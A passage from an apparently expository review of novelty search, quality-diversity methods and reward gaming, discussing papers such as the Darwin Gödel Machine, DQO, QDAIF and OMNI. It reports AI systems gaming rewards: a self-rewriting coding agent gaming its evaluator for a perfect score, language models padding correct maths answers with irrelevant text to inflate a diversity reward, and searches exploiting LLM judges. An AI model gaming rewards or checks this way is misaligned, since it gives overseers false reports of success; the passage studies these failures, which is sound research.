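Recent work has brought skill discovery and quality-diversity search closer together. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) automatically computes a descriptor from how a policy divides its time among state-action pairs. It uses random cosine waves to turn each pair the policy encounters into a long list of numbers, then averages the lists over the policy's runs. Policies that divide their time similarly get similar averages.

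A standard statistical method then compresses the average into the few numbers that best capture how policies differ, giving more weight to policies that score well on the task. A quality-diversity search uses these numbers as its descriptor and recomputes the compression as its archive grows.

The table compares AutoQD with SMERL, which adds a task reward to DIAYN, and with a search that used hand-made descriptors. It shows QD scores in units of 10,000, averaged over three runs. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis computed the scores on the grid of the hand-made descriptors, which should have favoured the search that used those descriptors.

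| Simulated robot | AutoQD | Hand-made descriptors | SMERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 1.6 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 0.02 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

SMERL scores low partly because it trains a small, fixed number of skills, which can fill only a few cells. A fairer comparison is the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different behaviours in a collection. On the Hopper, AutoQD scored 4.5 and SMERL 3.3.

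An automatic descriptor can still capture unimportant differences. On HalfCheetah, AutoQD found many distinct policies that slid slowly forward with subtle joint movements and scored poorly on the task. On Walker2d, it overemphasized the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg.

### Policies that repel one another

Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the archive and train a small group of policies together. Their method, RePPO, starts from a single score for the whole group:

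S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) × exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖²/ℓ²)

Here fᵢ is policy i's task score, bᵢ is its descriptor, and ℓ sets how close two policies must be to count as similar. The second sum covers every pair. If two policies score 100 each and behave identically, S = 200 − 100 = 100, so the second policy adds nothing. If their descriptors are a distance ℓ apart, S is about 163, and if they are far apart, it approaches 200.

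Increasing S amounts to giving each policy its own reward, which is the task reward multiplied by a weight W, plus a bonus for moving away from similar policies. But if a policy has three neighbours that behave identically and score equally well, W = 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, so the policy gets more reward by doing worse at the task. When Hedayatian and colleagues used the exact weight to train a simulated humanoid, every run collapsed. The best policies averaged a score of 282, compared with 8,336 when W was fixed at 1, so RePPO uses the fixed weight.

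The experiment compared 32 RePPO policies with 32 independently trained policies and with DCRL-ME, a recent method that keeps an archive. The descriptor was the share of time each foot touched the ground. Each entry below gives the average task score, then the Vendi Score.

| Simulated robot | RePPO | Independent training | DCRL-ME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,011 / 1.82 | 3,683 / 1.10 | 1,174 / 2.69 |
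| HalfCheetah | 4,419 / 6.02 | 9,125 / 1.04 | 4,471 / 5.55 |
| Humanoid | 6,130 / 6.38 | 6,744 / 1.28 | 4,263 / 3.27 |
| Walker2D | 4,035 / 4.59 | 6,191 / 1.15 | 3,214 / 5.21 |

Independent training produced almost the same behaviour 32 times. RePPO's variety lowered the average score by 9% on the Humanoid but by 52% on the HalfCheetah, where less common gaits were often slower. The best HalfCheetah policy's score fell much less, from 10,185 to 9,536.

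These figures exclude policies that scored below 10% of the best one found for the robot. On the Ant, the researchers raised the limit to 25% after inspecting the archives. Many of the stored policies stood nearly still with different legs raised, and a bonus for not falling lifted their scores above the 10% limit. Without any limit, the archives of DCRL-ME and another method looked far more diverse than RePPO's group. So in 2026, policies that only raise different legs can still be counted as diverse, even when the search includes a task reward.

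Variety also helped RePPO find a better strategy in Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. All the independently trained policies patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some of its eight policies into shallower water, and in four of five runs the best one operated just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy.

Hedayatian and colleagues also trained groups of five language models to solve mathematics problems. In the group based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the Vendi Score rose from 1.04 with independent training to 1.85, while average accuracy fell from 42.3% to 41.3%. The models differed mostly in presentation, such as whether they added Python code, because the descriptors measured how a solution was written, not which method it used.

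## Can a reward for novelty or diversity itself be gamed?

When Hedayatian and colleagues rewarded a group of language models for differing from one another, the models mostly changed how they presented a solution rather than how they solved the problem. This is a mild example of how a score for difference can rise without producing the differences people wanted. At least one experiment with language models led to outright reward gaming.

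### Deception and gaming need different remedies

Deception and gaming can each occur without the other, so novelty search, which was a remedy for deception, does not necessarily prevent gaming.

The maze reward is deceptive, but a robot that always drives the same route can't game it, because only robots that reach the exit get the top scores. A search that rewards the vacuum cleaner for the weight of dirt it collects may never get stuck, and its scores may rise steadily until it produces a robot with a punctured bag. Novelty search still raises a score, and nothing in the method guarantees that the behaviour people want will score highest.

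Both faults appear in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system that improves a coding agent by having it rewrite its own program. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps any that can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent. It picks new parents from this whole archive, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on the benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Scores dipped in rounds 4 and 56 on the way to better agents, and a version of the system that always continued from the latest agent did worse, so the archive helped against deception. However, in a separate experiment, an agent gamed its evaluator, getting a perfect score without solving the underlying problem.

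### A formal definition of gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward gaming. They compare a true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy, which training uses in its place. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect. A system can game the proxy if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

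J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner assigns each clean room a value of 1. The table shows three policies and two possible proxies.

| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
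|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The robot can game the first proxy by switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic, which raises its score from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. Under the second proxy, the same switch leaves the score at 1, and no other switch between fixed sets of rooms raises the score while lowering the true reward. Leaving out the kitchen is safe here because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts.

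The definition covers harm that could happen, whether or not it does. Under the first proxy, a robot that cleans all three rooms shares the top score, so training might find that behavior and do no harm. Skalse and colleagues still count the proxy as unsafe because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through or where it will stop.

### Why a safe reward gives no guidance

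The second proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the kitchen every day and nothing else. Its true reward is 1 and its proxy reward is 0. Another robot cleans the whole house on one day in six, chosen at random, and otherwise does nothing. Its average true reward is 3/6 = 0.5 and its average proxy reward is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy reward and halves the true reward.

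Skalse and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. If a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, a true reward and a proxy are safe together only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Designers rarely have a proxy that orders behaviour exactly as people would, and the only other safe proxy is a constant reward.

The simplest version of the proof compares policies with mixtures of the best policy, cleaning everything, and the worst, cleaning nothing. The kitchen robot scores the same as a robot that cleans everything one day in three on the true reward, and the same as a robot that never cleans on the proxy. A robot that cleans everything one day in six therefore scores lower than the kitchen robot on the true reward but higher on the proxy. Such disagreements are impossible only if every policy matches the same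 mixture on both rewards, in which case the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

If only a finite list of policies is considered, there is always a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as the policies don't all behave identically. Constructing that proxy requires knowledge of the true reward. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that act almost without randomness, doesn't provide this guarantee.

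A constant reward gives every policy the same score, so a system can neither game it nor learn from it. Removing the task reward without replacing it leaves selection to chance. Lehman and Stanley's random-selection runs came close to this, and they rarely solved the hard maze. Any reward that guides a search must rank some policies above others, and that ranking may differ from the one people want.

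The definition may be too strict for practical use. Skalse and colleagues point out that it takes into account good behaviour that the proxy undervalues, even if training would never find that behaviour. For example, a dishwashing reward would give a robot no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a gameable reward may cause no trouble in practice.

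*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive. In its definition, gaming occurs when training on a proxy leads to a low true reward, but only if the proxy was a reasonable stand-in to begin with. By that definition, the robots that left the open maze and drove across empty ground weren't gaming anything. Novelty was a poor measure of progress towards the exit on open ground, so the search lacked guidance.

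### A score that changes during the search

The theorem doesn't apply directly to novelty search. It covers environments with a finite number of states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A novelty score also depends on what other policies have done, so it gives no fixed ranking of policies to compare with the true reward's ranking.

Freezing the archive at any moment would give a ranking of all policies by novelty. That ranking would not rate all policies equally, and it would match people's preferences only by luck, so the theorem still gives reason to suspect that novelty can be gamed. But as the archive grows, behaviours the robots have just produced fall in the ranking, so a trick that always produces the same behaviour soon earns very little, while one that produces endless slight variations can keep earning, much as a television with random channels keeps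 rewarding a curious agent.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes researchers who used an evolutionary algorithm to repair a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. They scored each candidate on whether its output was in order, and the algorithm found a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as being in order. A reward for new outputs would not have favoured this program for long, since an empty list is new only once. But ten different numbers can appear in 3,628,800 orders, only one of which is correct, so programs could have kept earning that reward by shuffling the numbers in new ways, without getting better at sorting.

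### Is there anything left to game?

There is a good argument that dropping the task reward removes at least the most harmful kind of gaming, in which people get a false report of success. The owner of the vacuum cleaner sees that it has collected a lot of dirt and concludes that the floor is clean. A high novelty score only shows that the robot has ended up somewhere new, so the owner has to inspect the robot before using it. The score for using any single loophole also falls as more robots use it.

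Skalse and colleagues suggest that researchers could avoid gaming by pursuing methods that don't optimise a reward function, such as imitating people or constraining what a system may do. They don't include novelty search, which still selects whatever scores highest for novelty.

The main objection is that people rarely want difference for its own sake. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that measures of novelty and diversity stand in for what they call interestingness, which is harder to define. A system can exploit such a measure by producing many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. The four researchers include both inventors of novelty search, so the criticism comes from within the field. They similarly argue that an agent that chooses tasks by how fast it is improving at them could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations.

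They doubt that anyone can fix this with a better formula, and instead ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) also ties novelty to interestingness, describing novelty search as a way to find stepping stones past a deceptive goal when a notion of interestingness guides it.

If a diversity measure stands in for the differences people care about, a system can game it like any other proxy, by producing differences that raise the score but don't matter to people. In real cases, it is often hard to say which differences people had in mind.

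### The robot that walked on its elbows

In one cell of the map of gaits that Cully and colleagues made for their six-legged robot, all six feet spend 0% of the time on the ground. The team thought it was impossible to fill this cell, but MAP-Elites filled it. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. (The simulation ignored foot contact in the first few tenths of a second, so the robot had time to turn over.)

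Lehman and colleagues list this case among unexpected but valid solutions, separately from their cases of badly specified rewards. This seems right given the map's purpose. The robot did move forward with its feet off the ground, and a damaged robot needs as many kinds of gait as possible. If all its feet broke, walking on its elbows might be the best it could do.

There is still a case for calling the elbow gait gaming. Cully and colleagues present such descriptors as a way to record how much a gait involves each leg. Foot contact measures this well for an upright robot, but the elbow gait scores zero for legs that are carrying the robot. A robot with a broken leg might pick this gait because it appears to spare that leg, and then fall over. The mistake would do little harm, as the robot tests each gait and corrects its predictions. Whether the gait counts as gaming also depends on the robot's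 use, since an owner who needed the robot to carry a camera on its back would not regard the gait as a discovery.

The flip may have had causes other than the search for diversity. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) trained a simulated six-legged robot with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a diversity reward. In one set of tests, these robots also flipped over and walked upside down quite often. The paper describes this as a local optimum and relates it to the robot's lower legs, which extend above the knee joints. The PPO robots covered a median of 1.5 metres, compared with 3 metres for those from MAP-Elites.

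Another case that Lehman and colleagues describe conflicts more sharply with what researchers intended. Researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. The search found movements that struck the box in just the right way to force the fingers open, after which the gripper held the box firmly and the arm could carry it to many places. The variety was real, so this was not gaming the score in the narrow sense. But the search bypassed the restriction because doing so increased variety and neither the descriptor nor the performance measure discouraged it.

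### How text can look diverse

A language model has more ways than a walking robot to produce differences that don't matter, since two texts can differ in length, names, layout or topic without either being more useful. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) therefore keeps standard measures of word choice and meaning out of the reward and uses them only to evaluate the finished model.

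One part of their reward does encourage stories to use different names for people and places. In its simplest form, it finds the share of the other stories in the group that contain each of a story's names, averages these shares, and subtracts the average from 1. Suppose the only name in a story is its heroine's, Elara, and every other story also contains that name. The reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If the model adds nine invented names that appear nowhere else, the average drops to 1/10 and the reward rises to 0.9, even though the heroine is still called Elara.

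To prevent this, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos cap the number of names that count in the average at the number the original model typically used. With a cap of two, the padded story gets 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, the same as a story with Elara and one new name. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains models to give varied answers, warns that irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long answers could exploit a reward for diversity alone, and it penalises excessive length and answers in the wrong language. Both precautions address gaming that the designers foresaw, so they are weaker evidence that these rewards can be gamed than an observed case would be.

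### A determinant as a measure of diversity

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, did observe it. Their method, DQO (short for Diversity Quality Optimization), rewards a group of answers for covering many different meanings:

1. The model writes k answers to the same prompt, usually four.
2. A second network, called an embedding model, turns each answer into a list of numbers of total length 1, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
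3. The method computes the similarity of every pair of answers and arranges the results in a square table, or matrix, L.
4. The diversity score is the determinant of L, written det(L).
5. Training raises the sum of the answers' quality scores plus α × log det(L), where α sets the weight on diversity.

For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 1 if the answers have nothing in common (s = 0), 0.19 if s = 0.9, and 0 if they are identical. The lists can be drawn as arrows, and the determinant is the square of the area or volume they span.

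The average distance between answers is a simpler measure than the determinant, but it can reward duplicates, which the determinant does not. Let distance be 1 − s, and suppose two of four answers are identical and the other two both point in the opposite direction. Two of the six distances are 0 and four are 2, so the average is 8/6 ≈ 1.33. Four unrelated answers have a lower average distance of 1. The determinant is 0 for the two pairs and 1 for the four unrelated answers.

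Chen and colleagues saw this trick when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit, and then asked it 100 times.

| Training reward | Cities recommended | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | Tokyo (97) |
| Quality and average distance | 4 | New Orleans (48), Asheville (37) |
| Quality and determinant | 11 | Budapest (45), Chiang Mai (22), New Orleans (19) |

With average distance, two cities made up 85% of the answers. The determinant did better, although three cities still made up 86%.

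On broader tasks, DQO seems to have produced differences that people notice. In a small study, human raters on average found its answers more diverse than those from ordinary training for 17 of 18 prompts, and had no preference on the other. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DQO hardly changed the share of problems the model solved in one attempt (76.3%, compared with 76.8% for ordinary training), but raised the share it solved at least once in ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%.

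### The right answer, then something else

Chen and colleagues got those GSM8K results only after changing how they scored quality. At first they combined the diversity reward with a reward for a correct final answer, which developers commonly use for mathematics. The model learned to solve the problem and then write random or irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then went on to an unrelated question about the last digits of powers of five.

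This was gaming, because the extra text made the answers in a group less alike without lowering the quality reward, which the correct answer had already earned. The diversity reward created the incentive, since a model rewarded only for its final answer gains nothing by changing the subject. A better measure of diversity would not necessarily have helped. The determinant correctly measured differences in meaning between the texts, but readers wanted different ways of solving the problem.

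The researchers then tried multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the answer and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model gamed this reward too. After correctly adding up a man's lunch and coffee breaks, it invented and solved a new problem about the same man walking his dog. The added text resembled the prompt but was no more useful than the irrelevant text had been.

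Rewarding diversity only when the final answer is correct would probably not have stopped this either, because the padded answers were correct. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) uses this rule but also caps the diversity reward, which limits how much a model can gain from padding.

The gaming disappeared when Chen and colleagues used a reward model that judged the whole response, because irrelevant text could then lower the quality score. They give examples of the gaming but don't report how often it occurred, and they used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They acknowledge that needing a reward model is a limitation for reasoning tasks, where simply checking the answer is more common and takes less compute.

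A reward model's score also has to be weighted heavily enough relative to the diversity reward. In practice, DQO adds a constant γ to each diagonal entry of L to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when answers are identical. Before multiplying by α, two completely different answers earn 0.29 more than two identical ones when γ = 1, and 1.75 more when γ = 0.1. When Chen and colleagues lowered γ from 1 to 0.1 on a set of general instructions, the share of distinct four-word sequences in the model's answers rose from 69% to 96%, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44, even though the reward model still judged every answer in full.

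## How do these methods compare with learning a reward from human judgement?

Chen and colleagues stopped a language model from padding its answers by adding a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. Many developers train language models on this predicted rating alone, without rewarding diversity. The table compares this approach with novelty search and quality-diversity search.

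| | Reward modelling | Novelty search | Quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Comparisons between outputs | A descriptor | A descriptor and a performance measure |
| What training raises | Predicted human preference | Distance from other behaviours | Number of filled cells and performance within each |
| What comes out | Usually one policy | An archive of behaviours that were once new | The best solution found for each cell |
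| How it fails | The policy finds outputs that the reward model overrates | The search spreads into differences nobody wants | Both failures can occur |

A comparison shows which of two outputs a person prefers, but not how the two differ. If a reward model gives a romance and a horror story the same high score, a policy gets no extra reward for learning to write both.

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers also usually train against a model of average preferences. If 60% of readers prefer romance and 40% prefer horror, the reward model will tend to score romance higher, and the policy will tend to write only romance. A MAP-Elites grid with a cell for each genre would keep the best story of each kind.

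A reward model can also make training seem successful when it isn't, a problem that a novelty score avoids. If the reward model's scores are wrong, they can rise while the outputs get worse.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Training against a reward model improves the outputs at first. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising but true quality levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

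Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known early measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both reward models.

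In one version, the language model wrote n answers and the researchers kept the one that the small reward model scored highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation. They measured how far this selection shifted the outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For this method it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gain in true quality followed the formula

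R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors outweigh the gains. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by R = d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the original language model had much the same effect as stopping training early.

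For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to grow as the policy's outputs change. For example, if longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the policy learns to write longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. Random noise in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. In a simple case where half the variation in its scores is noise, only half of any apparent gain is real, but true quality still rises.

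The same problem arises when a language model grades answers directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such a grade as the sum of true quality, bias (such as favouring long or flattering answers) and noise. In this account, gaming occurs when training raises the bias instead of the true quality.

Over-optimisation still occurs in recent experiments. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model graded answers against a list of criteria, and its grades served as the training reward. These grades kept improving, while those from a stronger model rose and then fell. The stronger model may have made mistakes too, so its grades only approximate true quality.

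In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

More human judgements help, but each addition helps less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 set-up with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true quality grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, but growth in proportion to M fitted far worse.

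Some errors in a reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same number of points to every output but still ranks the outputs correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) traces over-optimisation mainly to errors among the highest-scoring outputs. In an extreme case, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that the top-ranked reward model on a public benchmark scored some gibberish above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

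Developers can collect new human judgements during training and retrain the reward model on them. If they divide the same total distance d into k rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from eight to sixteen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

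The growing archive in novelty search partly serves the same purpose as this retraining, because it lowers the score of a repeated trick, whereas a fixed reward model keeps rewarding it. But the archive can't correct a descriptor that records the wrong differences between behaviours.

### Learning what counts as different

Ding and colleagues use human judgement to learn the descriptor instead of the quality score. Their method, QDHF (Quality Diversity through Human Feedback), works as follows:

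1. Show a person three solutions and ask whether the second or the third is more like the first.
2. Describe each solution by a list of features, and compress the list into a few numbers, which serve as its descriptor.
3. Adjust the compression so that solutions the person judged similar get similar descriptors.
4. Run MAP-Elites using these descriptors.
5. Collect judgements on some of the solutions it finds, and update the compression.

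The researchers updated the compression four times because the first solutions are random and mostly poor, and the differences among them may not be the ones that matter among good solutions.

If the person judged the second solution more like the first, step 3 reduces the triplet loss

L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three descriptors, D is the distance between two of them, and m is a margin. The loss is zero when the third solution is at least m farther from the first than the second is.

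Suppose a person says that a picture of a bear in a river is more like a picture of a bear in a lake than one of a bear on rocks. At first, the river picture's descriptor is 5 units from the lake picture's and 2 units from the rocks picture's. With m = 1, the loss is 1 + 5 − 2 = 4. If training changes these distances to 1.5 and 3, the expression equals 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the loss is zero because it can't be negative.

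Ding and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot arm and a robot in a maze. The true descriptor was the position of the arm's tip in the first task and the robot's stopping point in the second. They used these positions to simulate the human judgements, 1,000 for the arm and 200 for the maze. The table gives QD scores from 0 to 100, measured on a grid of true positions. "Found" counts every solution the search produced, and "kept" counts only those in the final archive. AURORA learns a descriptor without human judgements, and the table shows the version that found the most.

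| Source of the descriptor | Arm, found | Arm, kept | Maze, found | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA | 53.0 | 17.6 | 40.0 | 19.4 |
| Judgements of random solutions only | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True position | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

QDHF found almost as much as the search that used true positions, but kept much less of it. In the maze, its final archive scored about half as high as the one from the search with true positions, and no higher than the one built from judgements of random solutions. The learned descriptor was apparently good enough to guide exploration, but it put some robots that stopped in different places into the same cell.

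Mistaken judgements affected the archive more than the search. When the researchers reversed 20% of the judgements in the arm task, the QD score fell from 72.5 to 62.6 for the solutions the search found and from 56.4 to 35.4 for those the archive kept. Reversing 5% made little difference.

The image task tests the idea better because nobody can write down a true descriptor for pictures. QDHF searched for varied images that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could produce from a single prompt. A model called CLIP scored how well each image matched the prompt. The similarity judgements came from DreamSim, a model trained on people's answers about 20,000 sets of three images. The comparison method generated the same number of random images and kept those with the highest CLIP scores.

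For 100 prompts about a single subject, people preferred the QDHF images 58.4% of the time and the comparison images 31.9% of the time. They found the QDHF images more diverse 66.7% of the time and the comparison images more diverse 24.8% of the time. Variety also helped with prompts such as "a brown car and a red clock", where the generator often gives both objects the same colour. For these prompts, people judged the QDHF images more accurate 52.8% of the time and the comparison images more accurate 40.6% of the time.

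These human ratings are more convincing than the rise in measured diversity, because the researchers used DreamSim both to guide the search and to measure the result. The ratings also show people don't always want more variety. For a prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people found the QDHF images more diverse, but more than half preferred the other set. For a city centre prompt, QDHF produced day and night scenes that otherwise looked much alike. The researchers think DreamSim did not generalise well to differences between cityscapes.

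### A language model as judge of quality and difference

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) introduces QDAIF, a version of MAP-Elites in which one language model writes texts and another judges both their quality and their differences. A person only has to describe the wanted differences in words. For opinion pieces about eating vegetables, the judging model was asked whether a text was positive or negative, and the probabilities of the two answers determined the text's cell. The performance score came from the probabilities of the answers to a yes-or-no question about quality or relevance. The writing model produced each new text from a prompt containing a few existing ones.

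The researchers tested QDAIF on these opinion pieces and on short stories about a spy and a politician. The stories varied in genre, from romance to horror, in ending, from happy to tragic, or in both. Each method ran for 2,000 iterations with five random seeds. QDAIF had significantly higher QD scores than four simpler methods, including one that searched only for quality.

In a separate test, GPT-4 both wrote and judged poems. The grid had five genres and five tones, and GPT-4 rated quality from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD score was 250. QDAIF averaged 130 after 200 iterations, compared with 76 for poems written independently and 99 for repeated rewrites of one starting poem.

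The same language models judged the texts during the search and computed these scores, so a method's advantage could come partly from texts the models overrated. The researchers therefore asked six people from the team and its colleagues to rate small samples without knowing which method had produced them. The human QD score in the table combines their ratings with the range of categories they recognised. The last two columns show how often people agreed with the model, and with each other, about a text's category.

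| Method | Human QD score | Average rating (out of 5) | Agreement with model | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% | 80% |
| Same examples in every prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% | 87% |
| Same examples, shuffled | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% | 67% |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% | 73% |
| Growing set of examples, no selection | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% | 60% |

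By this measure, QDAIF scored about the same as a method that did no searching and just reused three hand-written examples. People rated that method's texts slightly higher. The study may have been too small to detect a real advantage, since people read only five texts from each run. It also provides little evidence about coverage, because the researchers picked the five texts from across the range that each method had found.

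Overall, the model and a person chose the same category for a text 73% of the time, as often as two people did. When both people chose the same clear category, such as romance or horror, the model agreed with them 95% of the time.

### Signs that QDAIF games its judge

The model was less reliable about quality. Texts it scored higher generally got higher human ratings, but not among the very best scores, between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that some texts contained features that raised the model's score without making the text better. This doesn't prove gaming, since the relationship should be weak within such a narrow range of scores. But MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell, so it pushes texts into the range where the score is least useful for judging quality.

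The evidence of gaming is clearer in an experiment that replaced the judge with an embedding model, which turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning. The quality score was the text's similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the search found texts that closely resembled this phrase instead of good opinion pieces. The researchers ran four versions of the search once with each kind of judge. People gave the language-model runs higher average ratings in all four versions (1.7 to 4.3, compared with 1.3 to 2.3 for the embedding runs).

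Two other results suggest that the language model's scores might not reflect large differences in quality. When QDAIF started without hand-written examples, its QD scores were not clearly lower, but the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23. When the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter model instead of a 13-billion-parameter one to write stories, the QD score fell while human ratings rose from 3.43 to 4.03.

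The team also tried novelty search with the language model's categories as the descriptor and no reward for quality. On the stories that varied in both genre and ending, it had a significantly higher QD score than the search for quality alone, largely because it covered more of the grid. A search that rejected texts worded too similarly to earlier ones covered a fairly wide range but had low QD scores. Searching for novelty seems to have been more useful with the language model's judgements than with a comparison of wording.

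QDAIF still explores only the differences that people specify. When the researchers asked for stories in which either the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted.

### Choosing which tasks to learn

OMNI, a method developed by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model's estimate of what people find interesting to choose which tasks a reinforcement learning agent should practise. The agent still gets an ordinary reward for completing a task.

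OMNI first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since these are neither too easy nor too hard. It then tells a language model what the agent can already do, and the model labels the remaining tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the chance of practising a boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks were otherwise equally likely, this would raise the share of practice spent on interesting ones from 14% to over 99%.

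The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers took 15 tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 repetitive versions, such as collecting several pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks the agent could never complete. The table shows medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
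|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 14 | 78% |

OMNI also learned more tasks overall than learning progress alone, 82 compared with 55, even though it mostly ignored the repetitive ones. It did almost as well as a version in which the researchers labelled the tasks correctly as interesting or boring. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and many of the boring ones were obvious repeats, so this was a fairly easy test of judgement.

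In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks with OMNI, 2 with learning progress and none with random tasks. Much of this gap probably arose because the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks that were often too hard. The researchers also tested each agent only on tasks that its own method had generated.

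Letting a language model write the checks can create another loophole. For the task of slicing a potato with a knife, GPT-4's code checked that the agent had seen the potato, then that it had seen the knife, and then that the potato was sliced. The code itself did not check that the agent had used the knife.

### What a learned judge gains and costs

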